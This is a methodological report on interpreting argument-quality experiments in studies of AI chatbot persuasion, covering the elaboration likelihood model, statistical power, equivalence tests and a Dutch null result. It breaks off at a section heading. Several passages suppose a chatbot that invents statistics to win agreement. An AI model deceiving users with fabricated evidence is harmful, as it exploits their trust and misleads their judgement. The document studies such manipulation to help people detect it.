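# Interpreting small or null argument-quality effects in AI persuasion experiments

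## What an argument-quality experiment can show

An argument-quality experiment measures how much of a persuasive message's effect comes from the reasons it gives. Researchers write two versions that defend the same conclusion, one with good reasons and one with poor ones, give each version to a different group of people, and compare the groups' opinions afterwards. Social psychologists developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s to find out when people think about what they read or hear. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, can now shift opinions in conversation, and researchers use this method and related ones to study them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), for example, some participants discussed a conspiracy belief with a chatbot that had to argue without facts.

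These studies test whether an AI persuades people by giving them reasons or by some other means. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) contrasts rational persuasion, which openly engages a person's reasoning through arguments and evidence, with manipulation, which covertly exploits that reasoning, for instance by deception. If an AI's weak arguments work as well as its strong ones, that may be a sign of manipulation. The same result can also occur when a study has too few participants to detect a difference, when readers overlook the flaws in the weak version, or when nearly everyone already agreed with the message.

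### The design and the theory behind it

A hypothetical experiment compares a strong and a weak message in favour of making a town's buses free. The strong message reports that car traffic fell by a fifth in towns that abolished fares and stayed level in similar towns that kept them. The weak message reports that one driver enjoys having more company. A computer randomly assigns each participant to the strong message, the weak message or a control condition with either no message or one on an unrelated topic. Afterwards, everyone rates the proposal from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). Because assignment is random, any difference between the group averages that is too large for chance to explain must come from the messages.

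"Argument quality" here means how good the reasons in a message are, judged by some stated standard. Petty and Briñol (2008) stress in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* that the strong and weak versions of a message must argue for the same side. If one version argued for free buses and the other against, the experiment would instead test whether people notice which side a message is on. Researchers often use a pretest as their standard, though it is only one option. They ask people to think carefully about each argument and count it as strong if it prompts mostly favourable thoughts, which comes close to defining strength by its effect.

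Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, ran a simple argument-quality experiment with undergraduates. The students saw a magazine advertisement that gave strong or weak arguments for a product and featured either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens as endorsers. The strength of the arguments made more difference to students who had a stake in the product, and the type of endorser made more difference to those who had little stake in it.

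The elaboration likelihood model predicts that pattern. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) uses "elaboration" to mean careful thought about information relevant to the issue. How much people elaborate on a message depends on their motivation and ability. Motivation rises with involvement, meaning how much the issue matters to them, and with need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Ability depends on factors such as prior knowledge and freedom from distraction. When motivation and ability are both high, people take the central route and base their opinion on an examination of the arguments. When either is low, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues, features of the situation that can change an opinion without any examination of the arguments, such as an expert's title or the number of points in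 a message. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and in between people do some of each.

Whether something counts as an argument depends on the recipient. Petty and Cacioppo describe a cigarette advertisement set in majestic mountains. The scenery is information about the product's merits for a teenager who smokes for the image, but a pleasant backdrop for a non-smoker over fifty. Any liking it produces in the non-smoker comes by the peripheral route.

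The model implies that the difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments grows as people think harder. Petty and Briñol report that distraction reduces persuasion when the arguments are strong, because it interrupts favourable thoughts, and increases persuasion when they are weak, because it interrupts objections. Similarly, adding weak reasons makes a message more persuasive to people who only count the reasons and less persuasive to people who evaluate them.

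Researchers first varied argument quality to measure how much an audience was thinking. Using the method to judge the persuader requires a further inference, because an inattentive reader may respond equally to strong and weak arguments even from a scrupulously honest source.

### From a null result to a claim about reasoning

Philosophers sometimes describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to deliberate. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains that this idea is appealing because manipulation differs from rational persuasion, so it seems reasonable to suppose that it works without engaging the rational capacities. Subliminal advertising would be a perfect example if it worked the way people imagine. Some AI research uses the same idea. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) bases its classification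 of manipulative chatbot behaviour on covert influence that bypasses reason.

On that view an argument-quality experiment looks like a direct test, and the reasoning goes like this:

1. If an AI persuades people through reasons, its persuasion should weaken when its reasons weaken.
2. Its reasons weakened, and its persuasion did not.
3. So it did not persuade people through reasons.

The logic is fine, but it is hard to know whether line 2 is true. A null result, meaning an estimate that the study cannot distinguish from zero, is not enough on its own to show that it is.

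The two versions must actually have differed in quality, which can be hard to arrange because arguments can be weak in several ways. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, distinguished argument strength, roughly the probability that a proposal leads to the claimed outcome, from argument valence, the desirability of that outcome. They concluded that the usual materials mix the two. An argument for free buses can fail because free buses would not cut traffic, or because they would bring something nobody wants. Researchers normally include a manipulation check, such as a question about how convincing the arguments were, to confirm that the versions differed as intended.

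Recipients must also have been able to notice the difference in argument quality. In a Dutch study, *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), a weak message credited a new university exam with a rise in grades, but added that the same university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The tutorials could have explained the rise, yet the students' written thoughts almost never mentioned flaws of this kind. People who weigh reasons carefully will still respond equally to two messages if both look sound to them.

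A ceiling effect occurs when responses are already so close to the top of the scale that a real difference can't show up. If people who read nothing rate free buses at 93 out of 100 on average, even the best argument can add only 7 points, so the strong and weak groups will end up with similar ratings. Shen and colleagues chose a slider from 0 to 100 over a scale with a few fixed points partly for this reason. But a finer scale doesn't help with participants who already agree completely, so the choice of topic matters as much as the choice of scale.

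The study must also have been able to detect a difference if there was one, which depends mostly on the number of participants and how large a difference it was reasonable to expect.

If all of this holds, line 3 means that the difference between these good reasons and these poor ones had no effect. That does not by itself show that anything bypassed anyone's reasoning. O'Keefe (1995), in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, argues that relying on cues is often rational because knowledge is specialised, nobody can scrutinise every message, and trusting a credible source is sensible for a person with limited time. Shortcuts and careful analysis both fail sometimes. A person who accepts a chatbot's conclusion because the chatbot has usually been right has a reason for doing so, but that reason is about the source, so strong and weak arguments would persuade that person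 equally well. Comparing two sets of arguments cannot show whether the trust is deserved.

The link between bypassing and manipulation is also weaker than it first appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a dilemma for defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, the definition excludes guilt trips and nagging, since the target of a guilt trip still deliberates. If bypassing covers every non-rational influence, the definition includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. The entry also discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's proposal that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and that it can leave the target's rationality intact. A candidate who quotes scripture he doesn't believe in to win over religious voters relies on them to draw an inference. A chatbot that invents statistics would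 rely on its users in the same way. Its strong arguments could easily be more persuasive than its weak ones, but that result would not count in its favour.

### Three quantities in one invented study

Much of the confusion about null results comes from treating three different numbers as one. Suppose five groups of 100 people rate the free-bus proposal. One group reads nothing. The other four read either the strong or the weak message, labeled as coming from either an AI or a person, with one group for each combination. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. All the figures are made up.

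| Label on the message | No message | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Quality effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50 | 58 | 60 | 2 |
| Person | 50 | 54 | 60 | 6 |

The total persuasive effect is the change in opinion compared with the control group. For the strong message, it is 60 − 50 = 10 points under either label. Researchers often divide such a difference between group means by the standard deviation to get an effect size, *d*, which here is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports total effects as the percentage-point shift in agreement relative to people who had a neutral, non-political chat with ChatGPT.

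The quality effect is the persuasion produced by strong arguments minus the persuasion produced by weak ones. Here it is 2 points for the AI label and 6 for the human label. The difference between these two effects, 2 − 6 = −4, is called an interaction. The claim that people weigh an AI's arguments less carefully than a person's is about this interaction, so the 2-point effect alone cannot support it.

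The control group ties these numbers together. Since both messages share the same baseline,

quality effect = total effect of the strong message − total effect of the weak message.

If the weak message does not push opinion backwards, the quality effect cannot be larger than the total effect of the strong message. For the AI label, that maximum is 10 points, and the observed quality effect is 2 points. If these estimates hold up, the weak message moved opinion by 8 points, four fifths as much as the strong one.

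If the figures were instead 50 for the control group, 51 for the weak message and 52 for the strong one, the quality effect would be 1 point, smaller than before. But the strong message would have moved people just 2 points, so even an audience that responded only to good reasons would have shown a quality effect of no more than 2. There would be little persuasion of any kind to explain. If a study reports the 51 and the 52 but leaves out the control group, readers cannot tell whether both messages worked or neither did.

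### What a non-significant difference leaves open

The calculations below are worked from the invented figures, using the usual normal approximation.

With 100 people in each group, the estimated quality effect of 2 points for the AI label has a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 8.9. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that reflects its uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval here includes zero, so the result is null. But it also includes 8.9, and a quality effect of 8.9 out of a total effect of 10 would mean that the persuasion depended almost wholly on good arguments, so the study does not rule out either possibility.

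*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* explains that a non-significant result is an absence of evidence for a difference, not evidence that no difference exists. Such warnings are old but have not worked very well. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of significance tests and confidence intervals are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

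Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. A study can have high power for one question and very low power for another because the effects differ. The next table assumes that the strong message moves opinion by 10 points, the true quality effect is 6, and the true interaction is 4.

| People in each group | Power for the total effect (10) | Power for the quality effect (6) | Power for the interaction (4) |
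|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 80% | about 40% | about 13% |
| 300 | over 99% | about 84% | about 28% |
| 1,200 | over 99% | over 99% | about 79% |

A team that planned its study around the total effect and recruited 100 people per group would miss a real 6-point quality effect more often than it would detect it.

Interactions are harder to detect because they combine the random error of four group averages. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives a rule of thumb for balanced studies. The standard error of an interaction (the typical size of its random error) is twice that of a main effect, which here means the quality effect averaged over both labels. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is only a quarter of the main effect's. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size,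 so detecting the interaction equally well takes 4² = 16 times as many people. The multiplier depends on the form of the interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes interactions in which an effect reverses, disappears or merely shrinks, and warns that interactions are often modest in size. An AI label that makes readers somewhat less attentive to quality would shrink the quality effect, and detecting that kind of interaction takes a great many participants.

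It is a common mistake to conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. With 300 people in each group, the quality effect would be 6 points for the human label, with an interval from 2.0 to 10.0, and 2 points for the AI label, with an interval from −2.0 to 6.0. Only the first interval excludes zero. But the difference between the effects would be −4 points, with an interval from −9.7 to 1.7 that also includes zero, so the experiment would not show that quality matters more for the human label than for the AI label.

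A study can show that any effect of argument quality is too small to matter. It cannot show that the effect is exactly zero because, as *Making 'null effects' informative* notes, no statistical procedure can confirm that without measuring the entire population. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard method. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would interest them, ideally before they see the data, and use it to set an upper and a lower limit. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject effects above the upper limit and one to reject effects below the lower limit. If both succeed, any remaining effect lies inside the limits. Researchers need to justify the limits on grounds other than statistics. For lower back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of 9 millimetres, the point at which patients say they feel slightly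 better instead of the same.

In the bus study, researchers might treat a quality effect under 3 points as negligible. If the true effect were exactly zero, an equivalence test would need about 1,190 people in each of the two message groups to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within that limit. By contrast, an ordinary significance test with only 100 people per group will give a null result most of the time. Some researchers also report a Bayes factor, or use one instead, to measure how much better the data are predicted by an effect than by no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence for no effect, though with small samples it will often favour neither hypothesis by much.

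### Why a large quality effect is ambiguous too

A large quality effect does not prove that people followed the reasoning, because good arguments rarely differ from bad ones in logic alone. O'Keefe points out that the strong and weak messages in the classic experiments differ in several features at once, including the relevance of the evidence, the apparent self-interest of the sources and the desirability of the promised benefits. For example, the strong bus message includes a figure and a comparison between towns, while the weak one mentions a cheerful driver. A reader who believes anything that contains a statistic will favour the strong message without asking whether the statistic supports the conclusion, and researchers cannot distinguish that reader from a careful one in the data.

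The weak message can also create the gap. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) examined weak arguments from actual studies and found that some appealed to consequences that were irrelevant to the participants or even undesirable, so they worked as counterarguments. If a weak message about buses promises longer queues at every stop and lowers opinion from 50 to 45, while the strong message raises it to 60, the quality effect is 15 points, but a third of it comes from people's dislike of longer queues. They have understood the message, but noticing that queues are a nuisance takes much less thought than judging whether evidence supports a claim.

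Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity by keeping the conclusion, the promised benefits and the style constant and changing only the link between evidence and claim. The Dutch exam messages came close to this. But a cleaner comparison also makes the flaw harder to spot, so the strong and weak versions are more likely to persuade equally because readers miss the difference.

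## The student-exam arguments: defining strength by its effect

Petty and Cacioppo built much of the evidence for the elaboration likelihood model on one set of eighteen short arguments that universities in the United States should make students pass a comprehensive exam in their major before they graduate. Nine are strong and nine are weak or very weak. The topic suits research on students because a researcher can make the exam matter to them a great deal or hardly at all by changing where and when it would start.

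The first strong argument is that, in a five-year study, undergraduates' average grades rose by 31% after Duke University introduced such an exam, while grades at comparable universities without one rose by only 8%. The rest of the argument is that grades rose because students worked harder and staff taught better, and that other universities would see similar gains. The first weak argument is about a different effect, that the exam would make students more anxious. Another is that the exam would bring more support from parents. According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'*, Petty and Cacioppo barely discussed what made the two sets differ, noting only that the strong arguments contained statistics and data, and the weak ones quotations, personal opinions and examples.

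They had defined strength by a pretest of the kind described earlier, according to whether a message prompted mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable thoughts.

### O'Keefe's objection

O'Keefe objected in a 1990 textbook that this definition guarantees the model's prediction that strong arguments will persuade careful thinkers more than weak ones. He compared this to finding out by research that bachelors are unmarried, since researchers call arguments strong because careful thinkers like them, and then report that careful thinkers like strong arguments.

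The objection matters most for null results. If attentive students found the strong and weak exam arguments equally persuasive, that should count against the prediction. But strength is defined by its effect on attentive readers, so the researchers would conclude either that the arguments did not differ in strength or that the students were not attentive. Either way, they would consider their manipulation defective, and no result could count against the theory.

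"By definition" slightly overstates the case, because the definition concerns thoughts and the prediction concerns opinions. When the Dutch researchers later ran their own persuasion experiment, the balance of a student's favourable and unfavourable thoughts correlated with the student's opinion at 0.59, which is strong but well short of perfect. The pretest and the experiment also use different people. The predicted result could therefore fail to appear, but that would be surprising, and researchers would have good reason to blame the materials first.

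### The arguments as a measuring instrument

The best defense of Petty and Cacioppo is that they never offered a theory of good argument. In a passage that O'Keefe quotes, they admitted having "ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious". They wanted to find out when people think about a message, and for that they needed two messages known to have opposite effects on people who do think about them.

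An invented example shows why this use isn't circular. Undistracted students rate the exam at 70 out of 100 after the strong message and 40 after the weak one. Other students, who have to monitor a bank of flashing lights while they listen, rate it at 58 and 52. The definition all but guarantees the 30-point gap among undistracted students, but it doesn't guarantee that distraction will shrink the gap to 6, which is the effect the experiment was designed to test. If the undistracted students had shown no gap, the researchers would have been right to throw out the arguments and write new ones, because the test needs a gap that distraction could shrink.

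This defence works only if the researchers have grounds for saying who thought hard that don't come from the quality effect. Random assignment to the flashing lights provides those grounds. If they instead infer from a small quality effect that people weren't thinking, and then cite the same effect as support for the model, their reasoning is circular in the way O'Keefe describes.

### Why the defence does not cover tests of reasoning

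The student-exam arguments were not designed to measure whether an AI persuades people through reasons. If a chatbot presents strong and weak exam arguments, sorted by Petty and Cacioppo's method, and both persuade equally, its audience may have thought less than the pretest participants did, or the arguments may strike this audience differently. A new pretest with people from the audience's population would make the second explanation less likely. The study could then support a conclusion about how much people thought, but not about whether they respond to good reasons, because nobody has established that the strong messages contained any.

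A large quality effect would be no easier to interpret. If the chatbot had made up the Duke figures, careful readers would still have favourable thoughts, so the fabricated argument would count as strong. A sound argument that irritated its readers would count as weak. If the fabricated argument then persuaded more people than the sound one, the researchers would report that participants were sensitive to argument quality.

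The strong exam arguments may still be better than the weak ones. O'Keefe thought in 1995 that they plainly were, and that this was the most plausible explanation of the results. But he objected that this remained a hypothesis until someone judged the arguments by a standard independent of their effects. He did not think this required a complete theory of argument, because people can often agree that one argument is better than another while disagreeing about why.

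### Judging the arguments by an outside standard

In an early study, *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz asked participants to judge the exam arguments on strength (how probable the claimed effects were) and valence (how desirable they were). The strong and weak arguments differed in valence but not in strength. The weak arguments seemed to participants about as well supported as the strong ones, but they promised things that students wanted less.

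The Dutch researchers asked trained judges to assess the same material using a method by the argumentation scholars Schellens and Verhoeven, which sorts arguments into types and lists critical questions for each. The Duke argument, for example, includes the explanation that grades rose because students worked harder and staff taught better. The questions for an explanation include whether there is reason to doubt the thing it explains and whether other explanations are plausible. The judges saw no reason to doubt that grades had risen, but they found it plausible that students might have stopped spending time on irrelevant subjects, so the argument lost a point even though it was the model of a strong one.

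Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, worked through all eighteen arguments this way. They classed each answer as positive, negative or neutral for the argument, and sorted the questions by whether they concerned the probability or the desirability of the claimed effect. The table gives the average percentages.

| Answers to the critical questions | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
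|---|---|---|
| Positive, all questions | 89.66 | 71.41 |
| Positive, about probability | 54.83 | 35.31 |
| Positive, about desirability | 34.84 | 36.10 |
| Negative, all questions | 3.10 | 25.30 |
| Negative, about probability | 2.99 | 14.58 |
| Negative, about desirability | 0.00 | 10.73 |

The strong arguments did better overall, as O'Keefe had expected. Subtracting the columns (a calculation added here) shows that the whole gap in positive answers came from questions about probability, while the gap in negative answers came about equally from probability and desirability. Trained judges therefore found many weaknesses in probability, where Areni and Lutz's participants had seen no difference. The Dutch researchers concluded that the participants had missed these weaknesses.

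The scoring establishes that the two sets differ in the right direction by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone being persuaded. But the percentages are not a scale of how good the arguments are, because they count every question equally, and a single bad answer can make an argument fail. For example, an argument could show beyond doubt that the exam makes students anxious and still give no reason to introduce it.

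If ordinary readers notice desirability and miss probability, their opinions should depend more on desirability. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken tested this in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* by separately varying how desirable the promised effects were (valence) and how well the text supported them (strength), along with readers' involvement. Texts were more persuasive when they promised more desirable effects, but not when they supported those effects better, and involvement changed neither result. The researchers suggest that flaws in the support are harder for readers to see.

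A quality effect with the exam arguments therefore probably owes more to students wanting higher grades and wanting to avoid anxiety than to their assessment of the evidence. Wanting higher grades is a good reason to support an exam that delivers them, so the effect does reflect a response to reasons. But the worry that an AI could persuade users with a bad inference they don't notice is about whether people can tell if the evidence supports the conclusion, and readers seem to judge that poorly even when no AI is involved.

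Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders argue in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* that researchers should build their messages from normative criteria, meaning rules about what makes an argument good whether or not it persuades. They found that some weak arguments worked as counterarguments, while milder ones only promised something less attractive than the strong version did. Two experiments can therefore both produce a null effect of "argument quality" after testing different things. Defining strength by its effect also limits the advice researchers can give message designers, since a pretest can show that an argument works without showing why. Areni (2003), in *The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion*, had already called for a better account of why some verbal arguments persuade more than others, and looked for one in fields such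 as logic and jurisprudence.

Independent criteria also make it an empirical question whether better arguments persuade more. Drawing on his earlier reviews, O'Keefe (2006) reports in *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* that several normatively desirable practices commonly help a persuader, including spelling out the supporting evidence and refuting the other side's arguments. This is a finding because nobody had defined those practices by their success. If a normatively better argument persuades no better than a worse one, that is also a finding, in this case about the audience, and researchers can't dismiss it by saying the argument must not have been better.

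### Four manipulation checks compared

Researchers can use normative criteria to determine whether two messages differ in quality, but they need other checks to find out whether people noticed the difference. The most common is to ask people how persuasive or convincing a message is. Another is thought listing, in which people write down their thoughts and someone then classifies each one as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. Researchers can also code the text itself, for instance by counting its statistics.

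The four checks can give different results for the same pair of messages. If the Duke argument is the strong version, a weak version could be written in two ways. One replaces the rise in grades with an equally large rise in anxiety. The other keeps the rise in grades but adds that Duke replaced its lectures with tutorials in the same years, a device from the Dutch exam messages. The entries below are expectations based on the findings above, not experimental results.

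| Check | Anxiety in place of grades | Tutorials as a rival cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness | Probably shows a difference | Probably shows none |
| Listed thoughts | Probably show a difference | Probably show none |
| Normative criteria | Show a difference | Show a difference |
| Counting statistics in the text | Shows none | Shows none |

If a study used the tutorial version and found no quality effect, the reader would want to see the whole second column. Normative criteria alone would suggest that people don't care about bad evidence, but adding the listed thoughts would suggest that they didn't notice it, which calls for a different remedy.

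Listed thoughts are more useful for this purpose if researchers read them for content. Researchers usually count "I hate exams" and "the tutorials could explain that" as one unfavourable thought each, but only the second shows that the reader examined the evidence. Reading for content can still miss doubts that people don't write down.

Coding the text is often the only option when an AI writes its messages during a conversation, since there are no finished versions to pretest. Coding can show that one set of conversations contained more factual claims than another. But an invented statistic counts the same as a real one unless the coders also check its accuracy, and a true one may be irrelevant to the conclusion. Coding is therefore a good check on argument quality only if researchers have a good case that the counted feature makes the reasons better.

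### Rated and actual persuasiveness

Ratings are the easiest of the four checks to run but also the easiest to misread, because people can rate a message as persuasive without being persuaded by it. A 2018 review by O'Keefe examined pairs of messages that had both ratings and a measure of actual persuasion. The higher-rated message was the more persuasive one only slightly more often than chance would predict.

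People rate arguments partly by whether they agree with the conclusion. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann studied this in three experiments, which Hedrih (2025) describes in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. They wrote good and bad arguments for ten political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States. The good arguments offered statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. In a pretest, they had 49 people compare the arguments side by side to confirm that the good ones looked better.

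In the first experiment, participants stated their beliefs about eight of the topics and then rated arguments about them. They rated the good arguments higher, but the difference between arguments they agreed with and arguments they disagreed with was about three times as large. In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, in case answering the belief questions first had put people's own opinions in their minds. The pattern was the same.

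The third experiment included bad arguments that mixed evidence for and against the claim. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants preferred the version that matched their own politics. Since the evidence was the same, the preference must have come mainly from the conclusion.

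In a manipulation check, participants' prior beliefs mostly add noise, because random assignment spreads them evenly across the strong and weak groups, apart from chance differences. A large enough study can still detect a difference in ratings. The problem is more serious when participants rate a message after it has had a chance to persuade them. If agreeing with a conclusion raises the rating of its argument, a message that persuades people will get a better rating because it persuaded them. Deans-Browne and Singmann have yet to change people's beliefs experimentally, so this is an inference from their results. If it is right, a rating taken at the end of an experiment partly measures the outcome it is supposed to explain. When neither opinions nor ratings differ between the strong and weak groups, the ratings may then add little independent evidence that the arguments were equally good.

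Some evidence favours ratings. Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken (2022), in *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength*, compared an established questionnaire about argument strength with a new measure of readers' intuitive reactions. The questionnaire was good at predicting whether people accepted a claim and at detecting deliberate differences in argument quality, but the intuitive measure was not valid. The first result is open to the objection above, because people who already believe a claim will tend both to accept it and to like the argument for it. The second is harder to explain by prior belief, and it fits Deans-Browne and Singmann's finding that quality affects ratings, though less than belief does. Researchers can reasonably use ratings to confirm that readers see a difference between two messages, but ratings are a poor basis for predicting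 how far each message will move opinion.

Research on AI persuasion has a version of the same problem, because researchers often use one language model to judge another's arguments. Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked the same fifteen models with nine published automated methods. The rankings from the eight reliable methods agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Two of the eight methods score the argument itself. One uses a judge model to decide whether a text is better than a reference text, and the other uses a model trained on people's judgements of which of two texts is more persuasive. The other six methods score changes in belief or behaviour, usually in a language model simulating a listener.

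The gap between judged and actual persuasiveness does not seem to explain the disagreement, because methods that score the same kind of thing agreed no better with one another than with the rest. The average correlation was 0.13 between methods of the same kind and 0.30 between methods of different kinds, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few methods. The task seemed to matter more. The five methods that set rational persuasion tasks, some scoring arguments and others scoring changes of belief, agreed at 0.56. The three that set manipulative tasks barely agreed with one another, partly because some models refused to do them.

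This is mildly reassuring about using judged arguments to rank models at honest persuasion, but not about judging whether one particular message is stronger than another. The study had no new human participants, so it did not measure opinion change. It compared the judge model with people only on their judgements, and the model picked the same winner as humans in 77% of 211 pairs of texts. A judge model that matches human ratings this closely may well share the raters' mistakes too, including any preference for arguments whose conclusions they already accepted.

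## Two null results with the student-exam arguments

In 2002, the Dutch researchers who scored Petty and Cacioppo's arguments reported that good and bad evidence for a final university exam persuaded 60 students about equally. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton et al., 2016) found that 2,365 students told strong exam arguments from weak ones about equally well whether or not they enjoyed thinking. The first result is compatible with almost any effect a researcher might reasonably have expected, while the second rules out most of them. The power figures, conversions to *d* and confidence intervals around *d* in this section were calculated for this report and assume groups of equal size.

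### The Nijmegen experiment

The Dutch researchers tested whether readers respond to the evidence for a benefit when the benefit stays the same. Their text in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* proposed an oral final exam and promised three benefits. The strong version followed Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments, with some weaknesses repaired. To make the weak version, the researchers undermined one piece of support for each benefit.

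| Promised benefit | Support in the strong version | Support in the weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Average grades rise by 34% | Results from a university with the exam | The same results, but the university replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period |
| Teachers improve | The Ministry of Education confirms it | A teacher at Ghent University confirms it |
| Graduates start on higher salaries | Examples from the universities of Brussels and Leuven | One example from a hotel and catering school in Brussels |

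They ran a series of pilots to check whether people saw the weaknesses and judged the strong arguments to be strong, and adjusted the text where necessary.

The researchers randomly assigned 60 students at the University of Nijmegen to four groups of 15. Half of the students read that their own university would introduce the exam the following year, which was meant to raise their involvement. The other half read that the University of Leiden would introduce it in about ten years. Within each half, one group read the strong version and the other read the weak one. Everyone then spent about three minutes listing thoughts on the subject, marked each thought as positive, negative or neutral, and rated the exam on four five-point scales, such as good to bad and wanted to unwanted.

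The strength of the evidence had no detectable effect on opinions. The *F* statistic was below 1, and chance alone produces values around 1 on average. Strength also had no detectable effect on the number of positive or negative thoughts, and involvement did not change either result. The researchers concluded that the result contradicts Petty and Cacioppo's claim about argument quality in the broad sense, and that only the desirability of the benefits seems to persuade careful readers. They acknowledged that their students may have lacked the motivation or ability to notice the flaws.

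### What sixty students could show

Ebersole and colleagues later found a difference of *d* = 0.37 between strong and weak exam arguments. This is a reasonable benchmark for the expected effect, though probably too high for the Nijmegen experiment. The arguments in Ebersole's study differed in desirability as well as in evidence, and the students rated the arguments themselves, and such ratings are easier to shift than opinions about the exam.

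Pooling the two levels of involvement gives 30 readers of the strong version and 30 of the weak one. The standard error of *d* is then √(1/30 + 1/30) = 0.26, so if the true effect were 0.37, the estimate would on average be about 1.4 standard errors above zero. Significance requires about 2.0 standard errors, so only about 29% of such experiments would detect the effect.

Even that figure makes the design look better than it is, because the elaboration likelihood model predicts an effect of quality mainly among involved readers. Only 30 students were in the high-involvement groups, 15 for each version, and power for that comparison is about one in six. The true effect would have had to be about *d* = 1.06 for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If evidence had an effect of *d* = 0.37 on involved students and none on the others, the experiment would have detected that interaction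 about 11% of the time.

An *F* below 1 means that the estimated difference was smaller than about 0.26 in either direction. If the estimate was exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 0.52, which easily includes the benchmark. A Bayes factor is also inconclusive. The data are between 1.2 and 1.7 times as probable under no effect as under an alternative in which possible effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.37. The exact ratio depends on the value of *F*. Researchers commonly want a ratio of at least 3 before they call the evidence moderate.

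The involvement manipulation also had two problems. Students who read about their own university reported more involvement, but the difference was significant only in a one-sided test (*t*(58) = 1.82, two-sided *p* ≈ 0.07). These students also listed fewer positive thoughts about the exam, and the researchers suggest that they found it less desirable because they would have to sit it. On separate scales, some of them rated the exam as sensible and good but also unwanted and unpleasant. The manipulation was meant to make students read more carefully, but it may therefore also have changed how much they wanted the exam.

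The result does not show that the students went by cues. The strong version had a more impressive authority (a ministry rather than a single teacher) and two examples rather than one. Readers who went by authority and number should therefore have preferred it too, but the researchers found no preference for it among the less involved students either. In an experiment this small, some students could have gone by cues and others by the quality of the arguments without producing a detectable effect.

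### Flaws that readers miss and flaws they ignore

The students' thoughts are more informative than their ratings. The 60 students listed 302 thoughts, and only 2 mentioned the weaknesses in the evidence. Thirty students read the weak version, which had three planted flaws, so together they had 90 chances to object to a flaw. If each of the two thoughts was about one flaw, the students used 2 of those chances. The researchers considered the flaws easy to see, and inferred that people do not notice such weaknesses even when the subject affects them personally.

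Low power matters less here because the claim is about a proportion, not a difference between groups. At most 2 of the 30 readers of the weak version wrote down a flaw, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 22%. But the researchers asked for thoughts on the subject of the message, so a student who noticed the tutorials might still have spent the three minutes writing about the stress of an oral exam.

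The researchers considered two explanations, that readers missed the flaws or that they saw them and weren't influenced. These lead to different conclusions about the audience. A reader may miss a flaw by skimming past the sentence about tutorials, or by reading it without connecting it to the grades. In both cases the reader's opinion rests on evidence that looks sound. Another reader may see that the tutorials could explain the rise in grades and still support the exam just as strongly. That reader may have another reason, such as the salaries, or may not care about the evidence at all.

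A follow-up experiment could separate these readers. After recording opinions, the researchers would ask what else changed at the university, to identify readers who skimmed, and then what else could explain the rise in grades. Some readers will make the connection only because of the second question, so the researchers would also give a separate group a note about the tutorials before it rated the exam, and give a comparison group a note about some harmless detail. If only the tutorials note lowers support for the exam, most readers had missed the flaw. If neither note does, the flaw does not matter to them.

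The distinction matters for AI persuasion because a fact-checking label beside a chatbot's claims could help readers who overlook bad evidence, but would do nothing for readers who see it and don't mind. The Nijmegen thoughts fit better with readers overlooking bad evidence, and Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken interpreted their own null result for evidence the same way.

### Need for cognition, from 114 students to 2,365

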